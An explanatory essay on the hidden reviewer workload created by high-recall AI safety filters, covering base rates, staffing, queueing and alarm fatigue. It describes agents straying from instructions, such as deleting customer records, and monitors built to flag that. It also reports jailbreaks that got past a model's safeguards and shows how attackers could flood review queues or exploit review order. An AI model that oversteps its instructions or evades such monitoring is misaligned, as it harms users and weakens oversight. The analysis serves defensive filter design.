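# Reviewer workload as a hidden cost of high-recall AI safety filters

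## How safety filters create work for people

An AI safety filter is an automated classifier that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those it scores as harmful. AI companies use these filters to detect weapons development, cyberattacks, planned violence, child sexual abuse material and AI agents that stray from their instructions. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task with tools such as a browser or a database.) Companies often tune the filters to let almost nothing harmful through, but filters tuned this way also flag a good deal of harmless material. Somebody then has to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

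A user might ask an agent running on one of OpenAI's Astra models to tidy up a customer database, and the agent might start deleting records. A monitoring system detects a possible departure from the user's instructions and pauses the conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes what should happen next. The user opens a panel labelled "Review findings", reads the explanation, compares it with what they meant the agent to do, checks the recent changes, and then lets the task continue or leaves it stopped. The user does all of this review, since the procedure includes no step for an OpenAI employee.

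That user learns little from the flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the developer documentation for the same system, explains that a flag marks actions in need of review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed anyone. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the deletion may already have happened, and the user has to look for damage as well as decide what to do next. In some cases, such as on a phone, the user gets no detailed explanation and cannot resume the task. A business that has built its own product on OpenAI's models can subscribe to alerts, but each alert contains only an identification number. The business needs software to fetch the record, the field for the reason can be empty, and a person must then find the affected work in the company's own logs. Users and businesses may have to do this work even when the flag is false.

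### Four outcomes

Every case is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. The invented figures below are for a filter that inspects 10,000 cases in a day, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 8,911 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, 99 out of 100, or 99%. (Some sources instead give the false negative rate, which is one minus recall.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags, 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 99 out of 1,089, or one in eleven. Precision is low because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, so a 10% false positive rate produces ten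 times as many false flags as correct ones.

Reviewer load is the number of flagged cases each reviewer must decide in a given period and the time available for each. If three people share the day's flags, each has 363 to decide, or 79 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift without a break.

If the filter blocks cases outright instead of sending them to a reviewer, the 990 false flags become 990 refusals. The relevant measure is then the benign blocking rate, which is the share of legitimate requests, sessions or users that the filter stops, delays or downgrades. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first filters of this type raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that a later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Those rates are per query, and the share of people who ever run into a refusal can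 be quite different.

### Who decides, and what a careless decision does

Companies attach people to filters in four main ways, and the same lapse of attention does different damage in each.

A filter can block first and leave the affected person to appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Appeals rose more than sevenfold, to about 2,200 a day, and the proportion that succeeded rose from roughly 3% to 11%. These totals cover bans of every kind, including bans for opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how often safety filters err. They also leave out everyone wrongly banned who never appealed.

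Appeals create work first for the banned user, who has to log in to the disabled account and fill in a form before Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the case. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service and, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Since the block is already in place, a tired reviewer who confirms it without looking keeps an innocent person locked out, but doesn't restore access to the harmful accounts the filter caught.

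In a review queue, the filter only flags cases, and a person decides whether to act. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a queue for ChatGPT conversations about violence. Trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the case, escalate it for a more detailed investigation or ban the user, and in the most serious cases the company notifies the police. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a similar system that reads the completed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. A tired reviewer who wrongly dismisses a case lets through harm that the filter had already found.

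A case in Canada shows how much can depend on the human decision that follows a flag. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for what Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) describes as "furtherance of violent activities". The following February the account's owner shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that staff had reviewed the account and OpenAI had banned it, but that they had not found the credible and imminent planning the company then required for a referral to the police.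 Neither the letter nor the press reports suggest that the reviewers were overworked, and nobody can know what a referral would have changed. But the case still counts as a success when measured by recall, because the filter flagged the account.

The third way is to ask the user, as in the database example. The user then becomes the reviewer, and is unpaid, usually untrained, and busy with something else. Users do know what they asked for, which gives them one advantage over professional reviewers. OpenAI advises them to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they continue, the monitor stays on and can interrupt them again. Coding agents that ask permission before running a command put their users in much the same position. Users who answer carelessly can approve a harmful action or throw away legitimate work.

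Finally, a company can pass its flags to investigators outside. Federal law obliges US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates and from which police forces receive their leads. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had scanned public web data before training models on it. (A scan of training data sits at the edge of the definition of a safety filter, since no AI system was yet running, but its flags needed a human decision like any others.)

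Amazon had people check those flags only after it had reported them. Of 1,098,047 reports, 4,376 proved to be real, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. That is a precision of 0.4%, or one true report in about 250, even though the scanner rarely flagged harmless items. Amazon said it scanned "billions" of items; if that means at least two billion, the scanner flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800.

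NCMEC's analysts could do little even with the true reports, which lacked the information needed to trace an image to its source. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, calls them "inactionable" in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). A company that forwards unchecked flags takes up the time of people whose job is to find children in danger. Investigators who learn to discount a company's reports may also overlook its real cases, and these reports included more than four thousand of them.

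### Why designers choose high recall

There is a sound argument for preferring to catch too much. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *M* the loss from missing a harmful case and *F* the loss from flagging a harmless one. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted review, the filter should flag anything with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

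Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concedes that the company expected many false positives, but defends the choice because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on the model's cybersecurity filters, uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. This margin also helps against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model or its filters, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only these requests. By August, Anthropic had retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of blocked queries by about 85% in its own tests, while checking that it still generally flagged harmful and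 dual-use research content. Many of the false positives at launch therefore occurred because the classifier could not yet distinguish harmless queries from dangerous ones.

OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying out models, sometimes marks safe text as unsafe. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains, "It's better to catch too much than miss a genuinely unsafe response." Users can respond to a wrong label by clicking a thumbs-down button.

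Fear of blame also leads companies to flag more, and probably has a stronger effect than the arithmetic. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canadian ministers that it would keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, which it had already loosened, and periodically reassess its automated detection thresholds. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines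 Were Based On Misleading Data* argues that platforms over-report child abuse material because missing it can bring criminal penalties as well as public disgrace.

The amount of work that safety filters create is sometimes very large, but it is hidden because it is spread thinly over many people and the company that sets the threshold seldom has to add it up. Much of the work falls on people whom the filter's owner does not employ. A wasted review takes 79 seconds and leaves only a closed case, which looks the same whether the reviewer closed it rightly or wrongly. Harmful cases that the filter misses are easier to notice, because each has a date and often a victim, and a minister can demand an explanation.

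The Amazon reports show how long this extra work can go unnoticed. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculates that reports from Amazon's AI division rose from 84 a day in 2024 to over 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Amazon had deliberately set what it called an "over-inclusive threshold". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. In the meantime, newspapers and the sponsors of a Senate bill had interpreted the increase as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, though Amazon says none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

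Amazon (2026) eventually released the numbers in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about its reporting, and NCMEC noted better reports from Amazon in early 2026. But the letter gives the number of reports and not the hours people spent on them. Anthropic's published figures on appeals likewise omit how many people decide them and how long they spend on each one.

A bigger flaw in the cost formula above than its missing figures is that it treats *F* as fixed, as if a wasted review took up only its own few seconds. In a queue, each false flag also takes time and attention from the next case, which may be the harmful one. The measure that matters most is therefore end-to-end detection, the share of harmful cases that the filter flags and a person then reviews and correctly judges harmful. It equals the filter's recall multiplied by the share of flagged harmful cases that people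 review and judge correctly.

Suppose a narrower filter replaces the one in the table. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful cases and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The three reviewers now share 189 flags and have about seven and a half minutes for each. If they recognise 90% of the harmful cases at that pace, the system catches 81. With the broader filter, they receive 99 harmful cases but have only 79 seconds per flag, and they must recognise at least 82% of the harmful cases to catch as many. If they recognise only 75%, the system catches 74, seven fewer than with the narrower filter.

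When a flag has no effect until a person acts on it, a filter with higher recall makes the whole system catch less if the added load cuts the reviewers' success rate by a larger factor than recall rose. In this example, recall rose by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, so the system catches less if reviewers lose more than about an eleventh of their success rate. When a block stands until someone appeals, higher recall rarely reduces what the system catches, but it burdens legitimate users.

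## Estimating how many cases will reach reviewers

A company can estimate how many flags a filter will produce before switching it on. It needs the number of cases per day *N*, the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. The filter will then produce *Nbr* correct flags and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. Dividing the correct flags by the total gives the precision:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

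This applies Bayes' rule to convert the probability that a harmful case is flagged (the recall) into the probability that a flagged case is harmful (the precision).

A hypothetical AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and can use either of two filters. Each reviewer works six hours a day and spends three minutes on each case, and so can decide 120 cases a day.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
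|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Correct flags a day | 95 | 85 |
| False flags a day | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Total flags a day | about 50,095 | about 5,085 |
| Precision | 1 in 527 | 1 in 60 |
| Reviewers needed | about 417 | about 42 |

Filter A catches ten more harmful exchanges a day but needs ten times as many reviewers. There are so many more false flags than correct ones that the workload is close to *N* × *f*, regardless of recall.

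Three minutes is a plausible time for a first look. *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) puts the first inspection of an alert at a few minutes in security operations centres, where analysts check for possible cyberattacks. Alerts that seem significant then go to a second inspection, which can take hours or days. The table doesn't include this second stage. If each of Filter B's 85 harmful exchanges took another four hours, they would occupy 57 more people, which is more than the first look needs.

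### The base-rate fallacy

The best-known statement of the problem concerns intrusion detection systems, programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance. He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who test positive by about a hundred to one. Most people who hear the problem look at the 99% and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

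Axelsson then imagines a small office network that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and faces two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, raises two correct alarms and one false alarm a day, so its precision is about 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is about 58%. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. The office has one security officer, who probably has other duties. That officer could in theory check a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson expects that nobody would still care about the alarms when so few were real.

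The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares these requirements with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only about one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would have been real. The best detectors came close to the target, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the test.

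Axelsson's target, that at least half of all alarms should be real, was partly a guess. Nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, and the nearest evidence came from places like power stations and paper mills. A precision of 50% also suits one busy officer better than a large safety team. A company that fears a catastrophe may be willing to pay for sixty reviews to find one harmful exchange.

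Axelsson's choice of comparison has held up better. Designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real attacks they expect, rather than with the number of harmless events. About half of a filter's flags are correct when *f* equals *br*. To reach that point in the illustrative service, Filter A would need a false positive rate of about one in 105,000, more than 500 times lower than its current rate.

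Engineers still misjudge how base rates affect false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting malicious commands. Its developers checked for false positives, found far more than they expected, and only later realised that the base rate was the cause.

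It is easy to make the same mistake with benchmark results for AI monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports how often a monitor misses misbehaviour and how often it flags harmless behaviour, and warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm human overseers. To estimate how many flags to expect from these rates, a company also needs its own traffic and base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, a figure for malicious user queries that it uses as the closest available proxy. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses no more than 25% of harmful cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At that base rate, a monitor that just meets both thresholds has a false positive rate of about 2.8%. In the illustrative service, it would flag about 280,000 harmless exchanges a day, and only one flag in 3,700 would be correct.

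### Choosing a threshold

Most filters give each case a score and flag the cases that score above a threshold. Suppose Filters A and B are the same classifier with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from B's setting to A's adds ten harmful exchanges and 45,000 harmless ones a day, so only about one in 4,500 of the additional flags is correct. That is much lower than Filter A's overall precision of one in 527, which also counts the flags that B would raise. The company would need 375 more reviewers to find the ten additional harmful exchanges each day.

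Returns usually diminish like this. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, gives invented but typical figures. Cutting the false negative rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the false positive rate only from 0.3% to 0.42%, but cutting it further to 0.1% might raise the false positive rate to 2%. Gmail's developers set their spam filter to misclassify 0.05% of real emails, the same rate as Filter B, and accepted a false negative rate of 0.1%. They reasoned that users hate to lose a real email but don't mind deleting occasional spam.

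Safety teams usually have the opposite preference and may well want the additional flags. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted review, a one in 4,500 chance of harm is worth checking. Although the malicious-command detector's developers were unpleasantly surprised, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* still concludes that it is better to produce more false positives and "have human analysts available to sift through them" than to risk missing an attack.

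That argument works only if the analysts are available. Otherwise, each wasted review replaces one that might have found harm.

### What a limited team catches

The effect of limited staff is easiest to see by splitting end-to-end detection into three factors:

end-to-end detection = recall × share of flags reviewed × chance that a reviewer judges a true flag correctly

Suppose the company has 50 reviewers, who can review 6,000 cases a day in total. They draw cases from the queue at random and never make a mistake. With Filter A, they review 12% of the flags, and the system detects 0.95 × 0.12 × 1, or about 11%, of the harmful exchanges. With Filter B, they review every flag, and the system detects 0.85 × 1 × 1, or 85%.

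If reviewers recognised only 90% of the harmful exchanges they see, these results would fall to about 10% for Filter A and 77% for Filter B. Filter A's reviewers would probably do worse than Filter B's, because long runs of false alarms make people less attentive, but Filter A's result is much lower even without this effect.

When a randomly ordered queue holds more cases than reviewers can handle, the number of harmful cases they find is the number they review multiplied by the filter's precision. Higher recall then helps only if it doesn't lower precision. Reviewers would find more harmful cases with Filter A than with Filter B only if the company could review about 44,800 cases a day, which would take 374 people.

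Many teams can review only a tiny part of what passes through their systems. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses data from the payments company Worldline, which has about 200,000 transactions a day, and assumes that investigators can check 100 cards. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer decided 120 posts a day, they could review about one post in 1,100. Even correct alerts can go unnoticed when there are too many to review. Chen, Duncklee and colleagues (2022), in *PCAM*, quote an account of the Sony breach which says that security tools identified the malicious activity, but the alerts "were lost in a sea of 40,000 other alerts" that month.

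### Sorting the queue

Fraud investigators would not pick 100 cards at random, so it is unfair to judge Filter A as if its reviewers would. The Worldline experiments measure precision among the 100 highest-ranked alerts. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) similarly sets the review budget at a fixed percentage of transactions, between 0.1% and 5%, and fills it with the highest-scoring ones.

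If Filters A and B are the same classifier, the 5,085 highest-scoring flags in A's queue are exactly the flags that B would have raised. Fifty reviewers who start with the highest scores will find all 85 harmful exchanges among those flags and have time for another 915 cases. They review only 12% of A's flags, but these include at least 89% of the correct ones. When the order isn't random, the formula uses the share of correct flags reviewed, so end-to-end detection is at least 85%, which matches Filter B.

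So a low threshold need not reduce what a team catches, provided reviewers can sort the flags well and ignore the lowest-ranked ones, but it helps the company very little. More than 44,000 flags a day go unread, and a company that advertises 95% recall still detects only about 85% of the harm.

Good sorting depends on scores that differ among the top cases. If the classifier gives 20,000 exchanges the same maximum score, including the 85 that Filter B would have caught, reviewers can only choose among them at random, and they will find about 25 of the 85. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud with a limited number of analysts, compares a policy that selects payments for review by their estimated probability of fraud with one that selects the top share of recent scores. Both policies take account of the backlog. When scores saturated, the probability policy collapsed and the ranking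 policy held up. With a good classifier, though, ranking did worse than the probability policy in every scenario, raising the share of losses by 1.2 percentage points in the baseline and by 8.5 points at half capacity. This was because ranking sent analysts a fixed share of each hour's payments, however suspicious they were, and more alerts expired before anyone reached them.

The cases with the highest scores may also be the wrong ones to read first. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors on harmful requests, some of which the AI model refused and some of which it answered. The monitor gpt-oss-safeguard flagged refused requests 1.1 times as often as answered ones, and WildGuard flagged them 1.4 times as often. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores will therefore spend time on requests the model already refused before reaching some of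 those it answered.

Likelihood and severity can also differ, so fraud researchers count both the transactions they catch and the dollars they save. Facebook's reviewers face the same difficulty with posts that spread at different speeds. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "review value" that combines a post's severity, its predicted number of views and the time it takes to review.

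An intelligent attacker can exploit any fixed order of review by picking attacks whose alerts defenders rarely investigate, as Tong, Laszka and colleagues point out in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019). They model the problem as a game between a defender with a limited investigation budget and an attacker who knows the defender's policy and sees which alerts are waiting. The defender's best reply is to choose which alerts to investigate partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the state of the queue, so that no kind of attack is sure to escape investigation. In tests on network intrusion and fraud data, this approach did significantly better than the alternatives against such an attacker. Most users of an AI service won't know its review policy, but a persistent attacker could learn something about it by seeing which accounts get banned.

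Cases at the bottom of a sorted queue may never reach a reviewer. Makhijani and colleagues warn of this problem in low-priority queues and test a formula that raises a case's priority the longer it waits. Leaving cases unreviewed also stops the classifier from improving. It trains on reviewers' decisions, so, as Lykouris and Weng explain, it gets no new labels for cases that nobody reviews. If it wrongly gives low scores to a new kind of harm, sorting by score keeps reviewers from seeing the mistake and correcting it.

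### Waiting times near full capacity

A team can fall behind even when its size looks about right. Forty-two reviewers can decide 5,040 cases a day, and Filter B produces 5,085, so the backlog grows by 45 cases every day the filter runs.

Forty-three reviewers can keep up on average, but flags arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Call centres have the same problem, and Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, review the mathematics they use. Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *S* the average time per case and ρ the utilisation, the share of their available time that reviewers spend on cases. In a busy team,

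average wait ≈ (*S*/*n*) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2

where *c* is the standard deviation of the time per case divided by its average. The middle term does the damage. It is 4 at 80% utilisation, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

A related formula, Erlang C, also allows for the chance that a new case finds a reviewer free. Applied to Filter B, with flags arriving at random at a steady average rate throughout the six-hour day, it gives these results:

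| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | over 100% | grows without limit |
| 43 | 98.5% | about 4 minutes |
| 45 | 94% | about 40 seconds |
| 50 | 85% | about 4 seconds |

Facebook's simulator produced the same pattern with much messier inputs. Makhijani and colleagues used it to test a proposal to give reviewers in Texas an additional queue of posts. The extra queue raised the total workload by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. Reviewers had 1,660 hours available, so utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

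Managers therefore need to schedule some idle time, which grows with the square root of the workload. For a workload that would keep *R* people fully busy, Gans and colleagues recommend about *R* + β√*R* staff, where β rises with the cost of delay. With β equal to 1, Filter B needs about 7 spare reviewers on top of 42, and Filter A about 20 on top of 417. The larger team needs less slack relative to its size, but it costs far more in total.

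How much a delay matters depends on what happens during it. A delay of a few minutes makes little difference if reviewers read completed sessions, but when an agent is deleting a database or a user is planning an attack for that afternoon, a correct decision that comes too late counts as a miss.

These figures count only the reviewers at work. A service that runs seven days a week with reviewers who work five must employ about 59 people to have 42 at work each day, or 584 to have 417, before allowing for training, holidays and illness. Gans and colleagues report that staff turnover in many call centres exceeds 50% a year, and that recruiting and training a replacement can take two or three months. A company with similar delays can't hire quickly enough to handle a sudden surge in cases.

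### Bursts and uncertain inputs

Fifty reviewers can comfortably handle Filter B's flags on an average day. But if flags double for one hour, perhaps because of a news event or a faulty filter update, 695 cases will be waiting at the end of that hour. A new case will then wait about 42 minutes, and the team will need another four and a half hours to clear the backlog. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues describe the same weakness in security operations centres, which ideally have enough analysts for normal conditions but leave alerts waiting when arrivals surge, in *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*. Facebook's arrivals and staffing vary so much that its researchers gave up on formulas and instead replay historical cases in a simulator.

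According to Lykouris and Weng, a fixed threshold sends reviewers too many borderline posts at busy times and leaves the machine to misjudge posts that people could have checked at quiet times. Their algorithm estimates the harm from leaving a post to the machine, and sends the post to a reviewer only if that estimate, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that relying on the machine alone, or on people alone, can produce losses that grow in proportion to how long posts stay visible, while their algorithm's losses grow only with the square root of that time. In a safety filter, however, an attacker could exploit this flexibility by flooding the queue with harmless but suspicious requests and waiting for the system to become less strict.

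The false positive rate may itself be wrong. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same settings flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat. If Filter B's false positive rate rose by the same factors in live use, it would produce between 10,000 and 18,000 flags a day. Fifty reviewers working in random order would then detect 51% of the harmful exchanges at the lower figure and 28% at the higher one, instead of 85%. The company could restore the original flag rate by raising the threshold, but the filter would then miss more harmful exchanges. When the researchers raised the threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard in this way, the number of test requests that got past it rose from 162 to 270 out of 344.

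Small tests add random error. Filter B would flag about five of the 10,000 messages in the WildChat pool, but by chance it could easily flag two or nine. The company might therefore estimate anything from 2,000 to 9,000 false flags a day.

An error in the base rate affects the workload less than it affects how many harmful exchanges reviewers find. If 10 exchanges a day are harmful, not 100, Filter B still produces about 5,000 flags and needs about 42 reviewers, but they find only eight or nine harmful exchanges. If 1,000 are harmful, 49 reviewers find 850. Such rates are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. The company cannot learn the base rate from its flags alone,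 because they exclude the harmful exchanges the filter missed. A random sample of all traffic would avoid this problem, but 100,000 exchanges would contain only one harmful exchange on average, and 50 reviewers would need nearly 17 working days to read them.

Finally, the company has to decide what counts as one case. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event. In the Worldline experiments, several correct alerts about the same card count as several successes if the unit is a transaction, but as one if the unit is a card. If Filter B's flags come in groups of five from the same conversation, and reviewers judge each conversation as a whole, they make about 1,000 decisions a day instead of 5,085. Each decision will take longer than three minutes, so the company should time some before deciding how many people to hire.

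## How repeated false alarms change what reviewers notice

A reviewer's accuracy depends partly on what else is in the queue, although the staffing calculations treat it as fixed. Reviewers of Filter B's flags see about 59 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, and psychologists have spent decades studying the effect of long runs of false alarms on people's judgement.

### Sensitivity and criterion

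Signal detection theory separates two reasons a reviewer can miss a harmful case. The reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell harmful cases from harmless ones, may be too low. Their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before calling a case harmful, may be too high.

Signal detection theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how harmful each case is, which can be treated as a score. Harmful cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the score above which the reviewer says "harmful", measured from the midpoint between the averages. Both can be calculated from two observed rates: *H*, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer judges harmful, and *A*, the share of harmless cases judged harmful.

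*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*A*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*A*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose the reviewers on Filter B have a sensitivity of 2 and see all 5,085 of the day's flags. The table compares a neutral criterion with a stricter one.

| | Neutral (*c* = 0) | Stricter (*c* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flags judged harmful | 84% | 60% |
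| Harmless flags judged harmful | 16% | 4% |
| Harmful exchanges found, out of 85 | about 72 | about 51 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | about 13 | about 34 |
| Harmless exchanges judged harmful | about 790 | about 200 |

The reviewers can distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones as well as before, but they miss more than twice as many harmful ones. Their overall accuracy has still risen from 84% to 95%, because nearly all the cases are harmless and they now dismiss more of them. A manager who scored them on accuracy would think they had improved, even though a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would score 98%.

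This is why a stricter criterion can be a sensible response to a queue of mostly false alarms. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who wanted only to be right as often as possible would set *c* at about 2 and find about 13 of the 85 harmful exchanges. The neutral criterion is the best choice if missing a harmful exchange is about 59 times as bad as wrongly upholding a flag. Few reviewers will work out that ratio themselves, so they need their employer to tell them how bad a miss is compared with a wrongly upheld flag.

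The remedy also depends on whether reviewers' sensitivity or their criterion has changed. Reviewers who have lost sensitivity need more time or better evidence. If only their criterion has moved, they can still tell real problems from false alarms, so extra time alone may not help.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many false ones. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied it by threatening people with a shock. In one version of the experiment, people passed through three stages of warning and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz was interested in both fear and protective action, since a false alarm might weaken one without the other.

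Later experimenters gave people alarms to handle alongside other work, which is closer to a reviewer's job. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product. The system raised an alarm for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones (*d′* = 1.09). The students could not inspect the containers and had five seconds to send each one for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one.

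The alarm system was equally accurate for all the students. The experimenters varied only the share of containers that were bad, from about 5% to about 82%, which made the alarms' precision 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practised with the system and then learned its true error rates. By the second block of 100 containers, the group with 10% precision acted on only about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups acted on nearly all of theirs. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

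Those 16 students had good reason to ignore every alarm. Only one alarm in ten was real, so ignoring them all was right 90% of the time and left the students free to fill more supply orders. They could not check whether an alarm was real, and the points system penalized a miss no more than responding to a false alarm. The same strategy is dangerous in a real plant or with a safety filter, because there a miss is far worse than a wasted intervention.

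The experiment also shows that a vendor can't promise how reviewers will respond to its filter. Even if a classifier has the same recall and false positive rate at two companies, reviewers may pay careful attention to its flags where harm is common and very little where harm is rare.

### Responding as often as alarms are true

Some people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as are true, a habit called probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding hand-and-eye task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, and the other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same students, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty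 of the main task changed response rates modestly.

Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25%, that person makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75) and catches a quarter of the real emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch all the real emergencies.

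The habit may be less common than these results suggest. The average response rates in the chemical plant also looked like matching when precision was 50% or lower, but Manzey and colleagues found that these averages combined people with different strategies. Across all five groups, 35 of the 56 students used an all-or-nothing strategy. Those who responded to only some alarms usually responded too often for true matching. When 50% of alarms were real, for example, they acted on 66%. Perhaps they compromised because they were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether.

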